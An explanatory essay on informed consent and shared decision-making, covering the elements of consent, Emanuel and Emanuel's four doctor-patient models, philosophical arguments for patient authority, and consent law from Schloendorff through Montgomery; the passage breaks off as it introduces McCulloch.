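# Informed consent and shared decision-making: how patients hold authority over decisions they are not expert in

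## What does it mean for a patient to hold authority over a medical decision?

Informed consent is the voluntary authorisation a patient gives to a treatment after hearing what it involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. Shared decision-making is a way of reaching that authorisation in which the clinician explains the options, the patient says what matters to them, and they choose together. Both ideas are fairly recent. According to the encyclopedia article *Informed Consent*, the term "informed consent" first appeared in 1957 and serious discussion of it began only around 1972. Both ideas leave the final decision with the patient, who usually knows much less about the treatment than the person offering it.

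A man learns from a biopsy that he has early prostate cancer. His doctors can remove his prostate, give him radiotherapy, or monitor the cancer with regular tests and treat it only if it grows. Surgery may leave him leaking urine or unable to get an erection; radiotherapy carries some of the same risks and can also upset the bowel. Monitoring spares him both treatments while it lasts, but he has to live with an untreated cancer. His urologist has seen many men through each option, but the patient knew almost nothing about any of them a month ago.

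Authority here means the recognised right to make a decision that others must respect, whether or not the holder is expert in the matter. The urologist knows far more than the man about the medical facts, but that knowledge does not by itself give her the right to decide. Nor does knowing what he values, such as whether he could sleep with an untreated cancer inside him or how much his sex life matters to him at his age. His wife may predict better than he can how he would cope with incontinence, but she still cannot agree to the operation for him. The urologist may argue that he is making a mistake, but she may not operate until he says yes.

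Doctors can easily go from knowing the medical facts to judging which risks are worth taking. Veatch (1972), in *Models for Ethical Medicine in a Revolutionary Age*, imagined a doctor counselling a pregnant woman who has taken thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The doctor tells her that the odds are against a normal baby and that, speaking as a physician, she shouldn't take the risk. Medical training covers the odds, but it doesn't settle whether the risk is worth taking. Veatch called the doctor's mistake a "generalization of expertise".

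Facts and values are harder to separate than this suggests, though. Veatch himself thought that doctors can't present just the facts, because they need values to decide which facts are significant. A urologist who dwells on survival and mentions erectile problems only in passing may say nothing false and still sway the patient's choice.

The man faces a preference-sensitive decision, meaning that more than one option is medically acceptable and the best one depends on what the patient values. Bresser (2026), in *Shared decision-making in renal cell carcinoma*, describes a similar case, in which a 72-year-old with a small kidney tumour can choose an operation, ablation (destroying the tumour with heat or cold) or surveillance. A broken arm is at the other end of the range, since nearly every doctor and patient would want it set. The Institute of Medicine's *Shared Decision-Making Strategies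 for Best Care* uses that example but expresses doubt that clinicians can apply the distinction reliably. It proposes that, by default, patients should hear their options, and have a chance to see their choice honoured, in every decision that affects their health, finances or quality of life. That seems right as a point about authority, because the person with the broken arm also has to agree to treatment, even if there is less to discuss.

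### The five elements of consent

Bioethicists usually break informed consent into five elements: capacity, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and authorisation.

The man has capacity if he can make this particular decision at this particular time. *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), a report by the President's Commission that the US Congress set up to study medical ethics, bases capacity on how a person functions when deciding. The person's status and the decision they reach don't settle whether they have capacity, so a doctor cannot infer incapacity from a choice she dislikes.

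The Commission says disclosure requires the doctor to give the patient all relevant information about his condition and the alternative treatments, including benefits, risks, costs and any significant uncertainty. Understanding means that he takes this information in, which he may fail to do even if the doctor describes every risk accurately, for example because he stopped listening at the word "cancer". Voluntariness means that nobody has forced, coerced or manipulated him. If the urologist exaggerates the danger of waiting because she would rather operate, his agreement is defective even though he believes he gave it freely.

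Authorisation, the act of giving or withholding permission, is easy to overlook. When researchers for the Commission asked American doctors to define informed consent off the cuff, 59 percent mentioned telling patients about their condition and treatment, 47 percent mentioned risks, and 14 percent mentioned alternatives. According to the Institute of Medicine paper, 9 percent mentioned the patient making a choice or stating a preference. Off-the-cuff answers probably understate what those doctors knew, but most of the answers were about disclosure, which does not by itself give a patient authority over a decision.

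### Refusing and demanding

A patient has a broad right to refuse treatment but no matching right to demand it. With narrow legal exceptions, an adult with capacity may refuse any treatment, including one that would save his life. Veatch gives the example of competent patients who refuse blood transfusions despite what most people would think terrible consequences. The President's Commission listed three grounds on which a professional may decline to provide a service: it falls outside acceptable practice, it violates the professional's own deeply held moral beliefs, or it would draw on a scarce resource to which the patient has no binding claim. *Informed Consent and Incompetent Medical Patients* (Munetz, Lidz and Meisel, 1985) defines the patient's authority as a right to choose "among professionally acceptable alternative treatments".

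A man with prostate cancer can refuse surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring, but he cannot make a surgeon operate if his heart would not survive the anaesthetic. Refusing treatment only requires other people to leave his body alone, whereas getting treatment requires someone else to act, and that person also has a say.

This leaves doctors with a good deal of power, because they decide which options to offer. In *How shared is decision-making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation*, an observational study of cancer case meetings that patients attended, doctors told patients that the decision was ultimately theirs. The doctors also named therapies they did not recommend, and patients could not choose those. How much that matters depends on why the doctors excluded an option. The patient loses little when they rule out an operation that would be fatal. But if they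 exclude an acceptable option merely because they prefer another, the patient has less authority over the decision, even though nobody has overruled him.

### How doctors and patients share a decision

Bresser credits Veatch with the concept of shared decision-making, while the Institute of Medicine paper traces the term to the President's Commission. The two accounts are compatible, since Veatch wrote of "a real sharing of decision-making" ten years before the Commission made "shared decisionmaking" its name for what consent ought to be.

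Veatch proposed a kind of contract between doctor and patient, after rejecting three other models of the doctor's role. A doctor who acts as an engineer does whatever the customer orders and abandons his own moral judgement, while one who acts as a priest decides for the patient. Treating doctor and patient as colleagues is appealing, but differences of class, ethnicity, money and values make the shared goals that colleagues need a "pipedream". Under the contract, the patient's values set the framework and the doctor makes the countless small decisions within it. If the doctor cannot in conscience accept the terms, there is no contract. The patient can therefore control the direction of care without taking part in every trivial choice, which is important because a layperson could not assess them all.

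In 1997 Charles, Gafni and Whelan defined the idea more strictly. Their framework, as summarised in *AI-Simulated Patients for Training Shared Decision-Making*, has four elements: at least two people take part, information flows both ways, they discuss the options together, and they agree on a decision. Many later writers dropped the agreement. *Key components of shared decision making models* (Bomhof-Roordink, Gärtner and colleagues, 2019) compared 40 published models and found that 35 included describing the treatment options and 26 included the patient's preferences. Only 14 included mutual agreement, and only nine of those required doctor and patient to agree on the final decision. Whether a consultation counts as shared can therefore depend on the model used.

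A common version of shared decision-making has four steps. The clinician makes clear that there is a decision to make, describes the options with their pros and cons, and explores what the patient prefers. Then someone makes the decision, or they put it off. The later steps depend on the first. If the urologist begins with "we'll book you in for surgery", the man may never find out that he had a choice.

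In *Shared Decision Making*, Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012) turned the steps of shared decision making into three kinds of talk that clinicians could learn: choice talk, option talk and decision talk. They noted that patients can feel abandoned if the doctor hands them the whole responsibility. Other clinicians and researchers found "choice talk" and "option talk" too alike, and wanted more about patients' goals. In *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017) therefore revised the model to start with team talk, in which the doctor describes the choices, offers support and asks about goals. They suggest opening with "Let's work as a team to make a decision that suits you best". Option talk compares the alternatives and their risks. In decision talk, the doctor asks what matters most to the patient, and the two of them work towards a choice that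 reflects it.

The model is a teaching device, and its developers concede that it simplifies. The cancer specialists in *Examining How Technology Supports Shared Decision-Making in Oncology Consultations* recognised their own practice in it but said that they combine option talk and decision talk. Patients also had little input into its design. Seven of the 153 people who completed the 2017 survey of interested communities gave their role as patient.

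### Four models of the doctor-patient relationship

A further question is how far a doctor should go in shaping what the patient wants. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) gives four answers and applies each to the same patient. She is 43, recently divorced and newly back at work, and surgeons have found a 3.5-centimetre breast cancer that has not reached her lymph nodes. Removing only the lump and adding radiotherapy gives her the same chance of survival as removing the breast. At the time, the evidence on chemotherapy for women like her was mixed.

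| Model | The patient's values | The doctor's role | Autonomy means | What the doctor tells her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and the doctor shares them | Guardian | Assenting to what is best | Have radiotherapy, and chemotherapy too: a few hard months are worth it |
| Informative | Fixed, and she knows them | Technical expert | Control over her care | The figures for each option, the conflicting evidence, and the offer of a trial, with no recommendation |
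| Interpretive | Half-formed, perhaps in conflict | Counsellor | Understanding herself | Radiotherapy fits what she has said she wants; months of chemotherapy do not |
| Deliberative | Open to revision through discussion | Friend or teacher | Developing her values | Have radiotherapy and join a chemotherapy trial, partly for the sake of future patients |

The medical facts are the same in every row, but depending on the row, the patient is advised to have chemotherapy, to skip it, or to enter a trial, or she gets no advice at all. Autonomy also means something different in each model, so a doctor cannot choose between them just by deciding to respect autonomy.

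Few people defend the paternalistic model outside emergencies. In this model, the doctor selects information to encourage agreement, which undermines disclosure, and assumes that the patient shares her view of what counts as a benefit. Emanuel and Emanuel argue that the informative model also misunderstands patients, even though it seems to fit best with patient authority. People are often unsure what they want, and they can reflect on whether they want to have the desires they do. A doctor who recites figures and then waits for a decision doesn't help them with this. *Whose voice is heard*, a paper on psychiatric advance directives, adds that the informative model assumes a degree of health literacy that some patients lack.

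An interpretive doctor helps the patient work out what he values, but she risks presenting her own values as his. A frightened patient in a ten-minute appointment may well accept them.

Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model, in which the doctor tries to persuade the patient that some health-related values are worthier than others. Veatch asks where a doctor would get the expertise to judge this. Emanuel and Emanuel accept that doctors have no privileged knowledge of how health ranks against everything else in a life. But they reply that persuading patients does not mean imposing values on them, that the patient still makes the choice, and that people already expect doctors to argue for giving up smoking. They add that patients pick doctors partly for their values, as when a pregnant woman looks for an obstetrician who does few routine tests. That applies to patients who can choose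 their doctor, but a man whose clinic assigns him a urologist has not chosen her values, and he may find it hard to tell her moral opinion from her medical one.

They also criticised shared decision-making as the informative model under another name, because its advocates often described a division of labour in which the doctor supplies facts and the patient supplies values. The criticism fits some of those early descriptions, but it fits the four steps less well, since a clinician who explores what a patient prefers is already doing some of the interpretive doctor's work.

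### Consent without sharing, and sharing without choosing

Suppose the urologist recommends surgery, explains the risks and the two alternatives clearly, and answers the man's questions. He understands, feels no pressure and agrees. She never asked what mattered to him, and he never said. All five elements of consent are present, although the two shared only information. The man has still exercised his authority, though perhaps less well than he might have. The President's Commission would have objected, because it held that ethically valid consent is a process of shared decision-making, but that is a claim about how doctors ought to obtain consent.

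A patient can also ask his doctor to decide. Suppose they talk for an hour, he tells her about his marriage and his fear of hospitals, and at the end he says, "You choose." Elwyn and colleagues allow for this, since patients may want to know their options without carrying the whole responsibility for deciding. Bresser goes further and says that once clinician and patient have done the first three steps properly, it does not matter which of them makes the decision. That is plausible if the aim is a treatment that fits the patient's values. But the patient keeps his authority only if he gave the doctor the choice and can take it back. If she picks surgery, she still needs his consent before she operates, and he can withdraw it on the morning of the operation.

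## Why should the person who knows less make the decision?

Plato thought that people who need governing should go to someone able to govern, just as a sick man should put himself in a physician's hands. Most people now reject both ideas. But the encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* points out that the usual defence of democracy doesn't apply to medicine. Defenders of democracy can appeal to the Condorcet jury theorem, under which the majority of a large group is very likely to be right if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. A patient is only one person, so if a man with prostate cancer refuses an operation that ten urologists recommend, the theorem is a reason to trust their judgment over his.

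Defenders of patient authority have four main answers, which differ in how much they require the patient to understand.

### Doctors know the facts and patients know the values

The simplest answer is that the best treatment depends both on what each option does, which the urologist knows, and on how much the results matter to the man, which he knows. Emanuel and Emanuel found this division of labour in early accounts of shared decision-making.

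Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Patients' Preferences Matter*, a report for the King's Fund, a British health think tank, put this as an equation:

T = f(D<sub>M</sub>, D<sub>P</sub>)

T is the right treatment, D<sub>M</sub> is the medical diagnosis, and D<sub>P</sub> is the "preference diagnosis", the doctor's estimate of what the patient would choose if fully informed. In a Canadian study, expert physicians identified candidates for joint replacement on medical grounds alone. After a standardised conversation about the options and outcomes, only 8 to 15 percent of them said they wanted the operation.

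Doctors have to select which facts to give patients, as Veatch noted, and they can also arrange them, for example by putting the hopeful news at both the start and the end of a prognosis. Many patients also have no settled preference for the doctor to discover. In a back pain study that Mulley and colleagues describe, what patients wanted depended partly on what they had been told. Full information cut the share choosing surgery for a herniated disc from 47 to 32 percent, but raised it from 29 to 39 percent among patients with spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. Both changes made sense, because herniated discs usually get better eventually without surgery and stenosis does not.

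A defender can reply that this calls for better disclosure but doesn't give the doctor the right to decide. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent* (2021), suggest that researchers recruiting for a trial should start with the facts most people would find relevant and then ask whether the person wants to know more. A urologist could do the same, which would give patients some control over what they are told.

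Even with perfectly neutral disclosure, the division of labour explains why the urologist has to ask the man what he values, but not why he gets to decide. Either of them could combine her facts with his values. She could question him for an hour about his marriage, his work and his fears, and then book whichever treatment best fitted his answers.

### Patients as the best judges of their own interests

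The utilitarian philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". Bioethicists who follow him often defend this sovereignty as a way to protect patients. They argue that patients usually know their own good better than their doctors do, and care about it more, so they will tend to do better if they have the final say. This would give a reason for the patient, rather than the doctor, to weigh the options.

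There is some evidence that doctors misjudge what patients want. According to Mulley and colleagues, doctors believed 71 percent of breast cancer patients would rate keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7 percent did. Doctors also believed 96 percent of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but 59 percent did. No doctor thought avoiding a prosthesis mattered to women considering breast reconstruction, but 35 percent of the women said it did. Other studies in the report found that many elderly patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were far more wary of blood thinners than doctors imagined, and that doctors' advice to patients differed from the choices doctors made for themselves.

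The breast cancer figures compare patients' answers with doctors' beliefs about patients in general, so they don't show how well a surgeon would judge a particular woman after talking to her. Mulley and Elwyn also had a stake in the subject, since Mulley received fees and royalties for decision aids and Elwyn had started a group that develops them. Still, a gap between 71 and 7 percent is hard to dismiss, and doctors may rarely find out that they guessed wrong. The report illustrates this with Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure whose surgeon insists on a mastectomy. She later learns from a friend that hormone therapy might have slowed the cancer enough for her to die of something else first. She regrets the operation but never mentions it again.

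Patients make mistakes too. Mulley and colleagues report that 88 percent of patients with stable angina, a form of chest pain, wrongly believed that opening or bypassing a clogged artery would reduce their risk of a heart attack. Patients can also be wrong about how they will feel. A man who has never been incontinent has to guess what a year of it would be like, and he may adapt better than he expects. A urologist who has followed hundreds of men after surgery may predict his feelings better than he can. Some illnesses and treatments may be what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which change what people know or value so much that they cannot grasp beforehand what the experience will be like.

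Mill's followers can accept all this, because they only need patients to judge better most of the time and doctors to be bad at spotting the exceptions. A doctor who overrides only the patients she feels sure are wrong will override some who are right. That is a good reason for a general rule of letting patients decide, but it makes the patient's authority depend on how well other people can predict what is good for him. The encyclopedia article describes hypothetical algorithms or large language models that reliably predict which treatments a patient will be glad to have had. If protection were the only reason for consent, a patient who refused one of those treatments would have no argument for having his refusal respected.

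Protecting health also cannot explain why doctors must respect a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion and will die without it. *What Health Care Providers Know* (Groll, 2011) discusses a stranger case, that of a Mr. Johnson who would rather die than lose his baby toe. His doctor is confident that refusing the amputation is bad for him, and Groll asks whether she is in a position to know. Even if she is, she may try to persuade him but may not amputate against his will, so his authority must rest on something besides his good judgement.

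### Consent as a waiver of rights

One possible reason is that the patient has a right not to have other people touch or cut his body. Surgery without permission is battery. When a patient consents, he waives his claim against a particular person doing a particular thing to him, and nobody else can waive it for him while he has the capacity to decide. He doesn't need to be a good judge of surgery to hold this right, just as a homeowner can turn away a visitor without being right about the visitor's character. The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill similarly defend consent as a protection against assault, deceit, coercion and exploitation.

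This explains some otherwise puzzling judgements. A doctor who examines a man's testicles for cancer without asking wrongs him seriously, but she hardly wrongs him at all if she studies a mole on his cheek from across the desk. She is looking for cancer both times, and neither examination interferes much with his plans, but only the first involves touching an intimate part of his body.

Critics say that the argument assumes its conclusion, because "he owns his body" may just mean that he has the final say over it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a more informative reason. He says that if an architect ignores his wishes, he can always move out of the house, but "I cannot move from my body." The patient has to live in the body that the surgeon has operated on. This is a reason to treat bodies differently from most other things that experts work on, though it doesn't settle how much weight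 the patient's claim should have when refusing treatment will kill him.

The duty to inform is harder to explain. Property rights seldom oblige a visitor to describe the risks of letting him in, yet a surgeon must describe the risks of an operation. The usual explanation is that a doctor who hides the risks gets the patient's waiver dishonestly. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, imagines a physician who doesn't mention that removing a patient's prostate will make him sterile. The patient is unwilling to become sterile, but he signs the form. His signature doesn't justify the operation, because the physician got it by withholding something he had a duty to disclose.

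But patients expect more than honesty. If a urologist has explained a serious risk clearly and sees that her patient has misunderstood it, most people think she should explain it again, even though she hasn't deceived him. The right against interference doesn't obviously require this. Its defenders can plausibly add a separate duty to look after patients, but then the waiver cannot account for everything doctors owe them.

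### Consent as autonomous authorisation

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, who did much to make autonomy the leading justification for consent, require more of the patient. They argue that people are entitled to run their lives by plans they have chosen themselves, so a doctor may treat a patient only if the patient has autonomously authorised it. This requires the patient to decide voluntarily and to understand the treatment's purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. Disclosure is therefore valuable mainly because it helps the patient understand.

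Autonomy doesn't easily explain why doctors must respect some refusals. The encyclopedia article describes a patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. Without the operation he will have a moderate disability, and there is no time to correct his mistake. His refusal isn't autonomous in Faden and Beauchamp's sense, yet doctors may not operate on him by force. A few philosophers have argued that forcing treatment is legitimate in somewhat similar cases. Another reply is that autonomy just means having the final say over certain matters, however ignorant one is. But then autonomy can't also explain why a patient has the final say over his own body but not over his place on a transplant list.

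A patient seems to need less capacity to refuse treatment than to consent to it. Dougherty gives the example of someone too drunk to consent to anti-nausea medicine. Staff might be permitted to give it to her if she asks, because it is good for her, but it doesn't follow that they could force it on her if she refuses. This fits most people's intuitions, but it means that something other than autonomous choice protects her refusal. The obvious candidate is the right against interference.

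The two theories differ on whether a patient can validly consent without understanding. Suppose the urologist tells the man clearly that surgery may leave him leaking urine, but he is too frightened to take it in. He knows that she will remove his prostate, and he signs. If consent is a waiver, his consent can still be valid, because he permitted what he meant to permit and she hid nothing. If consent is autonomous authorisation, his consent is invalid, because he never understood one of the main risks. Many patients misunderstand what they agree to. Some theorists who stress rights also require comprehension. Dougherty counts Manson and O'Neill among them, because they think that consent depends on successful communication.

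### Does valid consent require comprehension or only fair disclosure?

Philosophers have debated whether valid consent requires comprehension mainly in connection with medical research. Many people who join clinical trials believe the trial is meant to give them the best care, when its purpose is to answer a scientific question. Bioethicists call this the therapeutic misconception. If valid consent requires comprehension, researchers have been experimenting on many people without their valid consent.

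Gopal Sreenivasan rejected that conclusion in *The Lancet* in 2003. He argued in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007) that people who hold the usual view confuse an ethical aspiration with a minimum standard, and make researchers wholly responsible for whether participants understand. He reasoned that comprehension matters because it lets people protect their interests. If an independent committee has confirmed that a trial is a good bet for the participants, counting only the benefits to them, a participant who misunderstands the odds is still protected.

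Bromwich replied in *Understanding, interests and informed consent* (2014) that very few trials meet this condition. Even a trial comparing two standard treatments usually adds blood tests, scans or biopsies that carry some risk and don't benefit the participant. The few studies that add no procedures are close to ordinary care, so their participants are right to think they are receiving care.

Sreenivasan's argument doesn't work for preference-sensitive decisions, though it might seem to fit ordinary treatment better because doctors offer treatment for the patient's own good. No committee can certify that prostate surgery is worth the risk for a particular man without knowing how he weighs impotence against living with an untreated cancer.

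Sreenivasan also asked why consent given in ignorance should count for less than a refusal made in ignorance, which everyone accepts. Bromwich answered that a doctor wrongs a patient by operating without her valid consent, but if she refuses out of ignorance, she may miss a benefit without anyone having wronged her.

Millum and Bromwich separate disclosure from comprehension in a different way. In a simplified version of their example, a drug can cause headaches, nausea and liver damage. In the first case, nobody knows about the liver damage, so the researcher warns a volunteer about headaches, nausea and possible unknown risks. In the second, she knows about it but gives the same warning. The volunteer understands the same things both times, so comprehension can't explain why his consent is valid only in the first case, where she has told him what she knows. Millum and Bromwich conclude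 that the purpose of disclosure is to stop the researcher from controlling his decision by controlling what he hears. She must tell him whatever she knows, has reason to think relevant to his decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear.

The volunteer himself has to understand only that she is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be permitting. Someone who agrees to a blood test permits a needle in the arm and the loss of a little blood, so a nurse who takes two pints goes beyond what he agreed to. Millum and Bromwich think the same rules apply to treatment.

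This sounds too lenient when the stakes are high. Millum and Bromwich consider Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial of a brain implant for epilepsy. He knows that surgeons will open his skull, but he probably hasn't grasped the serious risks. Millum and Bromwich agree that it would be wrong to enrol him. They argue that, even if his consent is valid, doctors also have a duty to help people make good decisions, and that this duty grows stronger as the stakes rise. In a case like Billy's, doctors should test the patient's understanding.

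Experts also seem to find ignorance more tolerable when the stakes are low. Beskow and Weinfurt asked a panel to agree on what people must understand before giving samples to a biobank, which stores tissue for research. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants still hadn't understood everything on the list after a review and a retest. For several items, more than 30 percent of the experts were unwilling to exclude people who had failed that item. According to a commentary on the website Bioethics Today, Beskow and Weinfurt suggested that understanding might be better seen as an aspiration.

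Dougherty thinks fair disclosure is sometimes not enough for valid consent. He imagines a medic who finds a refugee trapped in a shelter damaged by mortar fire. Pulling the refugee out carries a 50 percent risk of paralysis. Engineers could free him safely later, but there is a 10 percent chance that the shelter will collapse and kill him first. The medic could also prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot. They share no language, so the medic can only gesture that he wants to pull him out, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has disclosed all he can, but Dougherty argues that the refugee hasn't validly consented, because he doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. The medic must act on his best judgement of the refugee's interests.

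Millum and Bromwich could say that the refugee's thumbs-up waives his right, but that the duty of care still limits what the medic may do. The two views would often lead to the same action. Dougherty's seems closer to the truth about serious treatment, though, because it is odd to say that a man has accepted an operation if he has no idea that it might paralyse him.

Dougherty doesn't ask patients to understand everything. Someone who chooses not to read about minor side effects is responsible for his own ignorance. Someone who tries and fails to follow the details can still accept the risk, provided he knows roughly how likely and how bad the main dangers are and what the alternatives are. A layperson could meet this standard without learning much medicine.

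### Matching patients with like-minded doctors

Veatch came to think that clinicians could not obtain valid consent, even with better disclosure. In *Abandoning Informed Consent* (1995), he argued that they cannot guess which option will serve a particular patient's best interests. According to *Autonomy Amuck*, a critical review in The New Republic, Veatch held that those interests depend on the patient's beliefs and values as well as his health. Veatch proposed pairing patients with providers who share their deep values, so that the providers would guess better.

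A 1998 reply, *Abandoning informed consent: an idea whose time has not yet come*, objected that Veatch had applied a theoretical impossibility to a practical discipline. It argued that doctors can learn enough about patients by talking to them, and that pairing would be impossible on Veatch's own terms. The breast cancer figures give Veatch some support, since they suggest that doctors guess badly. But they don't show that doctors still guess badly after asking, which he would need to show to justify giving up on consent.

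Pairing might still help with the many small decisions that patients never hear about. Large decisions would be hard to pair for, because two people with the same religion and politics can disagree about whether impotence is worse than living with a slow cancer. The man would also need to know his own values well enough to pick a match, and many patients work theirs out only when they face a choice. Even if he found a surgeon who agreed with him about everything, she would still need his permission to operate.

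## How did the law move the decision from doctor to patient, and what did it leave with doctors?

The law required surgeons to get a patient's permission long before it required them to explain what an operation involved. In *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914), Mary Schloendorff said that she had agreed to an examination under ether but refused an operation, and that a surgeon removed a tumour while she was unconscious. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has a right to decide what happens to their own body, and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. Schloendorff still lost, because the court held that a charitable hospital was not liable for what its surgeons did. Cardozo's principle also did little to protect a patient who had agreed to an operation without knowing that it might paralyse him.

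### What a doctor would say and what a patient would want to know

Martin Salgo lost the use of his legs after doctors injected dye into his aorta to take X-rays, and he said nobody had warned him. In *Salgo v. Leland Stanford Jr. University Board of Trustees* (1957), a California appeal court held that doctors must disclose the facts a patient needs in order to consent intelligently. The case introduced the phrase "informed consent" into law. The court also allowed doctors some discretion in discussing risks, which left it unclear how much they had to disclose.

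Three years later, in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), the Supreme Court of Kansas set a rule that suited doctors. Irma Natanson had suffered severe burns from cobalt radiotherapy after a mastectomy. The court held that her doctor had a duty to explain the treatment and its hazards, but only as far as a reasonable doctor would have in similar circumstances. This rule is called the professional standard of disclosure.

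*Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) introduced the patient standard, the main alternative to letting the medical profession decide what patients should be told. Jerry Canterbury was 19 when a surgeon operated on his back without mentioning the roughly 1 percent risk of paralysis. He fell from his hospital bed the next day and became paralysed. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to find it significant in deciding about treatment. The court reasoned that if patients have a right to decide, doctors can't set the limits of that right.

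Suppose most urologists say little about impotence when they recommend prostate surgery, because they think men worry about it too much. Under the professional standard, a urologist who doesn't mention the risk has a good defence, and a patient who sues her will usually need another doctor to testify that she should have mentioned it. Under the patient standard, he still needs experts to testify about how common impotence is after surgery, but the jury can decide for itself whether a man in his position would have wanted to know. American states remain roughly evenly split between the two standards.

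One advantage of the professional standard is that doctors can find out what their colleagues tell patients more easily than they can predict what a jury will think a reasonable patient wanted to know. But the standard works only if doctors have good reasons for what they leave out, and the whole profession can leave information out merely from habit.

### Bolam and Sidaway

British courts took much longer to give up the professional standard. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), John Bolam had fractured his hips during electroconvulsive therapy. Staff did not give him a muscle relaxant, did not hold him down and did not warn him about fractures, and doctors at the time disagreed about whether they should have. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. The jury found for the hospital.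 This rule, called the Bolam test or the professional practice test, protects a doctor even if other equally competent doctors think the doctor was wrong.

In *Sidaway v Board of Governors of the Bethlem Royal Hospital* (1985), the House of Lords considered whether the same test should cover warnings. Amy Sidaway had an operation on her neck to relieve pain, and it damaged her spinal cord. She said her surgeon never mentioned this risk, which was below 1 percent. She lost, but the judges disagreed about why. Lord Diplock thought that deciding what to warn a patient about was as much a matter of medical skill as the surgery, and that hearing about risks could only put patients off treatment they needed. Lord Bridge mostly agreed, but said a judge could step in where disclosure was obviously necessary, for example if an operation carried a 10 percent risk of a stroke. Lord Scarman followed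 *Canterbury* and started from the patient's right to decide.

Lord Diplock accepted that a judge facing surgery, as "a highly educated man of experience", would want to know all the risks. He was confident that the doctor would tell such a patient whatever he asked. Lord Bridge said that doctors must answer specific questions truthfully and fully. That duty helps patients who know what to ask about, but a patient who has never heard of a risk can't ask how likely it is.

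Lord Bridge's example of a stroke came from the Canadian case *Reibl v Hughes* (1980). John Reibl had a stroke after surgery on an artery in his neck. He was about a year and a half short of qualifying for his full pension, which his surgeon could not have known from surgical training. Reibl said he would have postponed the operation if he had known the risk. The Supreme Court of Canada decided in his favour and held that medical opinion alone could not settle what his surgeon should have told him.

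The High Court of Australia went further in *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992). Maree Whitaker was nearly blind in one eye, had surgery on it, and then lost the sight in her good eye. The chance of that was about 1 in 14,000, which may seem negligible to someone with two good eyes. She had asked anxiously about complications, though not about this one. The court held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that the particular patient would care about it, even if most people wouldn't.

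### Montgomery and the material risk

Britain followed with the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies large, especially around the shoulders. Diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head comes out but the shoulders are too wide to follow. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, accepted that this was a high risk but did not mention it to her. McLellan thought serious harm to the baby was very unlikely, and that if she told diabetic women about the risk, "then everyone would ask for a caesarean section". She did not think caesareans were in mothers' interests.

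The baby's shoulders stuck, and it took twelve minutes to free him. He was short of oxygen during that time and was left with cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm. A caesarean would have avoided both injuries.

The Scottish courts rejected the claim. Medical experts had supported McLellan's silence, and the judges focused on the risk of grave injury to the baby, which was far smaller than the risk of dystocia. About 1 in 500 cases of dystocia among diabetic mothers damages the nerves to the baby's arm, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 cause cerebral palsy or death through lack of oxygen. Montgomery had told McLellan more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but the judges held that expressing a general worry, rather than asking a specific question, did not oblige McLellan to explain the risks. Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology, and her mother and sister were doctors, so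 few patients would have been better able to ask the right question.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or reasonably should know, that this particular patient would. The wording comes almost entirely from *Rogers*.

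The court said that whether a risk is material doesn't depend on its percentage alone, and that judges should also consider how the injury would affect the patient's life, how much the treatment could help, and what the alternatives are. Dystocia mattered even if the baby was unharmed, because the emergency measures for it include pushing the baby's head back into the womb and cutting through the joint at the front of the mother's pelvis. The lower courts had largely left out what the mother might go through.

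The judges gave two kinds of reason for dropping the Bolam test here. One was that society had changed. Patients could now read about treatments on the internet, in leaflets and on drug packaging, so the judges found it "manifestly untenable" for the law to presume that patients were medically uninformed and incapable of understanding. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because patients who read widely can still be badly wrong about their own treatment.

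The other reason applies however much patients know. Patients differ in how they weigh a longer life against a better one, or pain against disfigurement, and the court said that doctors cannot form an objective medical view about this. It also pointed out that doctors may disclose different amounts because they disagree about how much respect they owe their patients, rather than about medicine, and all of them would pass the Bolam test. Lady Hale, who agreed with the result, suspected that McLellan's preference for vaginal birth was partly a moral judgement rather than a medical one.

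Doctors can still withhold some information. A doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who says she doesn't want to hear about them, or consult an unconscious patient who needs urgent treatment. Under the therapeutic exception, a doctor may also withhold a risk if she reasonably believes that disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health. The court warned against using this exception for patients who might choose badly, and McLellan could not rely on it because she feared the choice her patients would make.

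*Montgomery* changed the law less in England than in Scotland. The English Court of Appeal had already said in *Pearce v United Bristol Healthcare NHS Trust* (1999) that doctors should normally disclose a significant risk that would affect a reasonable patient's judgement, and English judges had been following that ruling. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, had given broadly similar guidance since 1998.

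### McCulloch and the list of options

The duty in *Montgomery* covers "reasonable" alternatives, but the court did not say who decides which ones are reasonable. The UK Supreme Court answered that question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023).

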